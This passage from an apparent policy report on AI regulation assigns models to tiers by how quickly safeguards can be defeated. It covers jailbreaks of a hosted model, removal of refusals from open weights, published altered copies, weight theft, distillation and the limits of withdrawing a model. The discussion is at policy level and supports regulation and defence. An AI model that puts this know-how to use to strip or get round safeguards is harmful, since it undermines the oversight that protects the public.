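Measuring by money has similar problems. The price of computing keeps falling, and the $50 estimate leaves out the data, which may cost hundreds of times as much. An attacker can also finish sooner by renting more chips, since many chips can share the work of each step. A budget is more useful for defining the attacker. A rule could be based on how many hours a person with $10,000 and no private data would need. The tier should be in hours or days because defenders have to respond within a certain time. A test report should also list the steps, computing cost and data so that others can check the result.

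### Whether anyone can certify a minimum time

A certified lower bound would be especially valuable for open weights, because nobody can withdraw the model if its tier turns out to be wrong. One might hope to guarantee that an attacker needs at least some number of updates by proving that the model's weights have zero mutual information with the dangerous data, meaning that knowing one tells you nothing about the other.

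Rosati and colleagues show that this cannot work by itself. Let γ be the amount of information left in the model and B(γ) the guaranteed minimum number of updates. Rewriting the weights in other coordinates leaves γ unchanged, so the guarantee has to be the same for every version of the model. It must therefore hold for the version that learns fastest:

B(γ) ≤ the smallest hitting time among all the rewritten versions

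where the hitting time is the number of updates until the attack succeeds. Their one-update example, the very simple model that starts with no information about its task, then fixes the value at zero. Since that model has γ = 0 and a hitting time of 1, B(0) can be no more than 1. The most that a complete absence of information can guarantee for every model is that the attacker will need at least one update.

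The proof does not rule out every kind of certificate. A valid one would have to limit how much progress any permitted attack can make at each stage of training. That would require assumptions about the attacker's learning rate, method and computing, which an attacker who has downloaded the weights can ignore. The figures from Glarou and Jaggi have the same problem. Their attacker used the fastest learning rate and schedule they tried, but two million tokens is no guarantee against someone who also changes the coordinates.

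The need to collect training data sets a minimum on how quickly a model can be made dangerous, but only until one person shares a good dataset. Examining the model cannot show whether anyone has. For now, a regulator would have to rely on skilled testers trying and failing to make the model dangerous, even when they are free to rewrite its weights, train it and supply missing information.

### Where systems B and C belong

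System B belongs in the hours tier because its only safeguards are trained refusals. The earlier assumption of four hours seems long compared with the Financial Times' ten minutes, and none of the defences in TamperBench would move the system to a slower tier.

System C, whose developer filtered out dangerous biology, is harder to place. Its 20 days consisted of collecting the missing information, which doesn't require access to C. The illustrative scheme assumes an attacker who has done all possible preparation before getting the model. Applied strictly, that assumption removes the 20 days and leaves only the time needed to supply the information or train on it, which has been hours in experiments so far. C therefore also belongs in the hours tier, unless testers who already have the relevant data work on it for more than three days and fail. In that tier, its developer would have to give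 about 60 days' notice instead of 40 and get the regulator's approval.

Filtering would still make C safer than B. Many people who would spend ten minutes removing refusals will not spend weeks and tens of thousands of dollars assembling expert data, so fewer will try and fewer will succeed. The expected loss reflects this difference even if both systems are in the same tier. In the invented figures, it was half as large for C as for B. A legislature that wanted to give filtered models credit in the tiers could count the time spent gathering data, but then one leaked dataset could move every model with the same gap into the hours tier on the same day.

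## Changes of access: release, theft, altered copies and catching up

A leaked dataset is useful only to people who can train the model on it, and whether they can depends on how the developer offers the model. The same weights can take months to misuse through one form of access and minutes through another, so repurposing time depends on both the model and the form of access.

### One model, several forms of access

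On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including filters that block many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations, which use it to defend computer systems.

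One of those organisations can find a software flaw with Mythos 5 by asking it to look. A Fable 5 customer who wants the same help has to get past the filters first. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, two governments and several outside firms spent thousands of hours on attacks before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. That figure is Anthropic's own total across many testers, so it isn't a repurposing time. But the gap between the two products is clearly large, and none of it comes from the weights.

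Anthropic has kept this split in later versions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). VKTR describes a planned programme that would split access more finely, giving some biomedical researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber protections still in place. Those customers could turn the same weights to sensitive biology or chemistry uses within seconds, while sensitive cyber uses would still take much longer.

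The table sets out five common forms of access. The details vary between companies.

| Form of access | What the user can change | What the provider can see | What the provider can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered chat | Instructions | Requests and answers | An account, or the whole service |
| Developer interface (API) | Instructions, tools and surrounding software | Requests and answers, if the contract lets it keep them | The same |
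| Fine-tuning service | Also the weights of a private version that the host runs | Also the training data | Also the private version |
| Vetted access | Much the same as an API, with fewer safeguards in the way | Also who the customer is and what the work is for | Also the customer's vetted status |
| Downloaded weights | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |

How much a provider can learn about past use of its API depends on the records it keeps. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that paying users of Anthropic's earlier models could opt out of data retention, as some regulated industries require. For Fable 5, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, even where an earlier contract promised to keep none, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. A provider without records can still block requests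 as they arrive, but when it learns of a jailbreak, it can't check who has already used it. A change in a contract can therefore slow the provider's response even if the model and its filters stay the same.

Vetting works only while access stays with the people who were vetted. VKTR links to a report that an unauthorised group gained access to a restricted Anthropic model within days of its launch. The safeguards on the public version hardly mattered for that group.

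### Withdrawing a hosted model

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both products. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both products off for everyone. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* says the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

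The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. People disagree about how serious this was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes the former White House adviser David Sacks, who said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and exposed a few minor flaws. In its later tests, many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the one working demonstration in Amazon's report. If that is right, the order did little to keep this ability from attackers, who could have used other models.

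Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

This host needed hours to cut everyone off and more than two weeks, some of it spent on negotiation, to restore the public version with a narrower fix. A regulator that measures response time should ask for both figures. Withdrawal is fast but affects every customer, though a company that knows its customers better can target it more precisely.

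The episode also shows that existing law is poorly suited to controlling access. Rozenshtein points out that an export control on the weights alone would not have applied to ordinary users, because the weights of a hosted model never leave the company's servers. It would mainly have shut out Anthropic's own foreign staff, perhaps including people needed for the repair. Tech Policy Press describes what crosses the border as access to a capability. It is unclear whether current law treats such access as an export.

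### Weights that nobody can recall

If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the same letter on 12 June would have achieved very little, because three days is enough time for people to download and copy a model. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) notes that a website can take down a model, but people who already have it can keep sharing it. The French company Mistral released one of its models through a file-sharing network designed so that no single party could control it.

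A recall would fail even if almost everyone complied. If 10,000 people have a model and 99% of them delete it, 100 copies remain, and any one of them is enough for the model to spread again. Licences that forbid harmful uses are also hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in the licence.

A hosted system can move between tiers in both directions, as A did when its host closed a published jailbreak. Publishing the weights moves it to a faster tier in one step, and the developer can't undo that.

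Theft is just as irreversible, but at first it gives the weights to only one actor. If the thief keeps them private, the system is in the hours tier for the thief, while everyone else can still use only the hosted version. The system moves into the hours tier for everyone else only if the thief shares the copy.

Someone can copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model to imitate the answers of a better one. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that Chinese laboratories have used fraudulent accounts to distill American models and then released the resulting models as open weights. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has said that Moonshot AI built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Fable. A host can't recover the answers by closing the fraudulent accounts, so a hosted system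 may help create an open-weight model that makes the hosted system's safeguards less useful.

### Ready-altered copies

Removing an open-weight model's refusals takes minutes, but most people who want such a model don't need to do it themselves, because somebody else has already published one. An NPR report of May 2026, reprinted as WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, found that one large public library held more than 6,000 models whose refusals had been removed by a single technique, up from about 600 in 2024.

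The count is weak evidence of how many people use these altered copies or how well they work. It probably includes many versions of the same few popular models, and it leaves out models altered in other ways. Still, someone who wants an altered copy of a well-known model has a good chance of finding one.

For that person, the repurposing time is roughly the time needed to download the file. The assumptions behind the table are two bytes per weight, a connection of 100 megabits a second, and chips with 80 gigabytes of memory that rent for $2 an hour each.

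| Model size | File | Download | Chips needed, at least | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 16 GB | 21 minutes | 1 | $2 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 3 hours | 2 | $4 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 44 hours | 25 | $50 |

Even the largest of these would fall in the illustrative scheme's hours tier, which runs up to three days. Storing the weights less precisely can shrink the file to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality.

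The hardware is an obstacle for a person with a laptop, and setting up 25 chips to run one model takes some skill. The need for this hardware also means that large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where, as NTIA observes, legal measures such as takedown requests are more likely to work. The owner of the data centre can be asked to stop running the model, even though the model's developer has no say.

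That obstacle shrank in September 2026, when a company began selling access to altered open-weight models, including a version of GLM-5.3. Customers send requests through a web browser or an API, according to SC Media, so they don't need the chips or the skill. Repurposing GLM-5.3 now takes about as long as opening an account.

The company says it wants defenders to be able to copy what attackers do, and some security firms find such models useful. The company was working on measures to prevent violence but had not yet introduced robust identity checks. A hosted service like this is easier to regulate than a downloaded copy because its operator can see requests, check customers and close accounts. A readiness-based law could apply the hours tier's duties to that operator, though customers who object could go back to downloading models.

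Evidence about how people use altered models is mostly anecdotal, because the models run on private machines. NPR cites a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an altered model to research an attack. It also mentions lawful uses, such as police simulations of terrorist plots.

### How far behind open-weight models are

An altered copy can do only what the original could. An attacker who wants a capability that only hosted models have must either defeat a host's safeguards or wait for an open-weight model to catch up. Several groups have estimated this wait, which is a time to capability.

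| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Various tasks | 5–22 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | An index of general ability | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Length of tasks a model can complete | Up to 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
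| Barry, 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The lag seems to be longer on long tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that its own two figures may differ because developers behind the frontier tune their models more heavily for popular benchmarks, or because open models struggle more with tasks that have many steps. AISI's cyber results show the same pattern, though it treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because it had only a few simulated networks to test on. But a real attack is more like a long task than a short one, so a regulator who has to choose one figure should probably plan around six or seven months for serious attacks and expect open models to give some help with parts of them sooner.

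AISI warned in July that its figures did not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview, which had made a large jump in hacking ability in April. GLM-5.3 was released in August, but if it trails closed models by six to seven months, it is only level with those from early 2026, before that jump. Its release therefore doesn't show how long open models will take to match Mythos Preview.

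When a capability becomes available in open form, it may also be cheap to use. At list prices, one of AISI's long attack runs cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

The lag limits the adaptation buffer, and for the same reason it gives a tier assigned at release a limited life. Let T be the repurposing time of a hosted system, L the lag in days before an equally capable open-weight model appears, and t the number of days since release. If the open model takes almost no time to redirect, the shortest time in which an attacker can get the capability from either source is

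min(T, L − t)

until day L, and almost nothing afterwards. For system A, T is 70 days. With a lag of 150 days, attacking A is the quicker route until day 80. After that it is quicker to wait, and by day 120 the wait is down to 30 days.

A's own repurposing time hasn't changed, so A should stay in the months tier, but the public can now infer less about the danger from its tier. The scheme tests systems in the months tier every three months, so with a lag of four months, A would be retested only once before an open equivalent may be available. A regulator would need to track the lag as well as the systems, as NTIA recommended to the US government in 2024.

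### What open weights are good for

A rule that puts nearly every capable open-weight model in the fastest tier has a drawback, because open weights have benefits. AISI notes that people can run the models privately, adapt them and pay only for the computing, and that some safety research is impossible without the weights. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a leading model, as Just Security points out, and many can't afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones.

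Another benefit on AISI's list is that a provider can't change or withdraw the model once somebody is using it. For the same reason, the provider can't stop people from misusing it. Customers lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June. A hospital that had built a service on it would have had to find a replacement the same evening, but could have kept the service running if it had used downloaded weights instead.

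Strict rules in one country may also change who supplies the models more than how many there are. The Manhattan Institute cites figures from a large model library showing that Chinese open-weight models had 41% of downloads in the year to February 2026 and American ones 36.5%. If American developers had to wait for approval and Chinese ones did not, some users would switch to Chinese models. Tech Policy Press sensibly argues that a ban on open models would be a mistake, but that this is no reason to exempt them from duties to reduce risk.

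American law may also set limits. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether model weights count as speech. The hours tier's requirement for a regulator's approval would be such a scheme.

### Releasing a model in stages

A staged release widens access gradually, so that problems can appear while the developer can still act on them. NTIA says the stages can last weeks, months or sometimes years. At the government's request, OpenAI staged the release of GPT-5.6, giving it only to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, cites an 8 July report that the government had cleared a general launch.

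Every stage of that release was reversible. Publishing the weights is not, so when that is the last stage, the order of the stages and what testers do in each matter more. Weeks of hosted use can reveal jailbreaks but almost nothing about how the model behaves after someone retrains it. A developer could therefore add a stage before publication in which vetted researchers get the weights and try to make the model dangerous. NTIA mentions giving weights to such researchers but not to the public. Each researcher who has the weights would also be another possible source of a leak.

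The Manhattan Institute proposes that American developers publish capable open-weight models on a regular, known schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. In return, the developers would get the legal permission they want to cooperate against threats such as distillation, since competition law may otherwise forbid that cooperation. The schedule would help defenders by letting them start preparing before they had seen the model. The institute admits that the target is narrow, since the models have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

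The stages used so far have been shorter than the 60 days that System B's defenders needed in the invented example. GPT-5.6's stage lasted about 12 days, and GLM-5.3's lasted two weeks before its weights were public.

### When to re-tier, and who would know

A regulator should reconsider a system's tier whenever its quickest route to misuse may have changed. The difficulty is finding out.

| Event | Who knows first | Can the system return to a slower tier? |
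|---|---|---|
| The host weakens a filter or widens vetted access | The host | Yes |
| Someone finds a jailbreak | The finder, who may keep quiet | Yes, once the host closes it and new tests fail |
| The developer publishes the weights | The developer, in advance | No |
| Someone steals the weights | The thief, and perhaps nobody else for months | No |
| Someone posts an altered copy | Anyone who searches for it | No |

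Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks, which regulators could also use. It rates how much new capability a jailbreak gives, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack still takes, and how easily other people could find the technique. The last two are similar to the components of repurposing time. A jailbreak that needs an expert and many retries barely changes a system's tier for a novice, but one that works the first time and is already online moves the system to the fastest tier for everyone.

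Nobody outside the US government knows what standard it applied in June. The Atlantic Council article recommends published criteria for restricting a model that is already in use, with a notice period and a way to appeal. Emergency orders would need a written finding of harm and would lapse after 30 days unless the government had new evidence. These rules would work well for moving a hosted system to a stricter tier, because the host can restore the service if the alarm was false. A time limit makes less sense for published weights, because the danger would continue after the order lapsed.

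The same article warns that companies may stop sharing information if what they disclose can trigger enforcement. This problem is severe for re-tiering, because the host is often the first to know and has the most to lose. The government still relied on the host when it lifted the controls. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the letter lifting them cited Anthropic's promises to detect and report security risks, and reserved the right to reimpose the controls. A law could reduce the incentive to hide problems by letting a host that promptly reports one keep its tier while fixing it, and by heavily penalising concealment. It would still need outside testers and someone assigned to search public libraries for altered copies.

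### System A after a leak

If an intruder copies system A's weights, the copy keeps the trained refusals but lacks the filter and the monitoring staff. That makes it much like system B, so the table uses B's repurposing time of four hours, which is a high estimate for the leaked copy.

| Day | Event | A's official tier | Actual repurposing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The host releases A | Months | 70 days |
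| 100 | An intruder copies the weights | Months | 4 hours for the intruder, 70 days for others |
| 130 | The host discovers the theft and reports it | Hours | The same |
| 140 | The intruder posts the weights online | Hours | 4 hours for anyone with the hardware |
| 141 | Someone posts an altered copy | Hours | A download |
| 190 | Defenders finish 60 days of preparation | Hours | A download |

For 30 days the official tier is wrong and only the intruder knows. The defenders are ready 90 days after the intruder could first misuse the model and 50 days after the public could. If the host had noticed the theft at once, those delays would have been 60 and 20 days. Quick detection can't make up for the leak, but it could protect people against most later users if the intruder waits long enough before sharing the model.

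The duties of the hours tier no longer fit very well. Nobody can give advance notice of a theft, and the regulator can't refuse a release that has already happened. Shutting down the hosted version would take A away from its lawful customers and leave the thief's copy running. It may be better to give vetted defenders a version with fewer safeguards, since attackers already have one. The host should also have the public version retested, because someone with the weights can practise attacks where no one is watching for failed attempts.

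The duty that matters most is the one to guard the weights, which applies in every tier. The invented damage figures give a rough idea of its value. A's expected loss was $25 million a year and B's was $200 million. If p is the chance that A has leaked, its expected loss for the year in millions of dollars is

25(1 − p) + 200p = 25 + 175p

Better security that cuts p from 5% to 1% saves $7 million in the first year. The total saving is larger because a leaked copy would still be available the year after.
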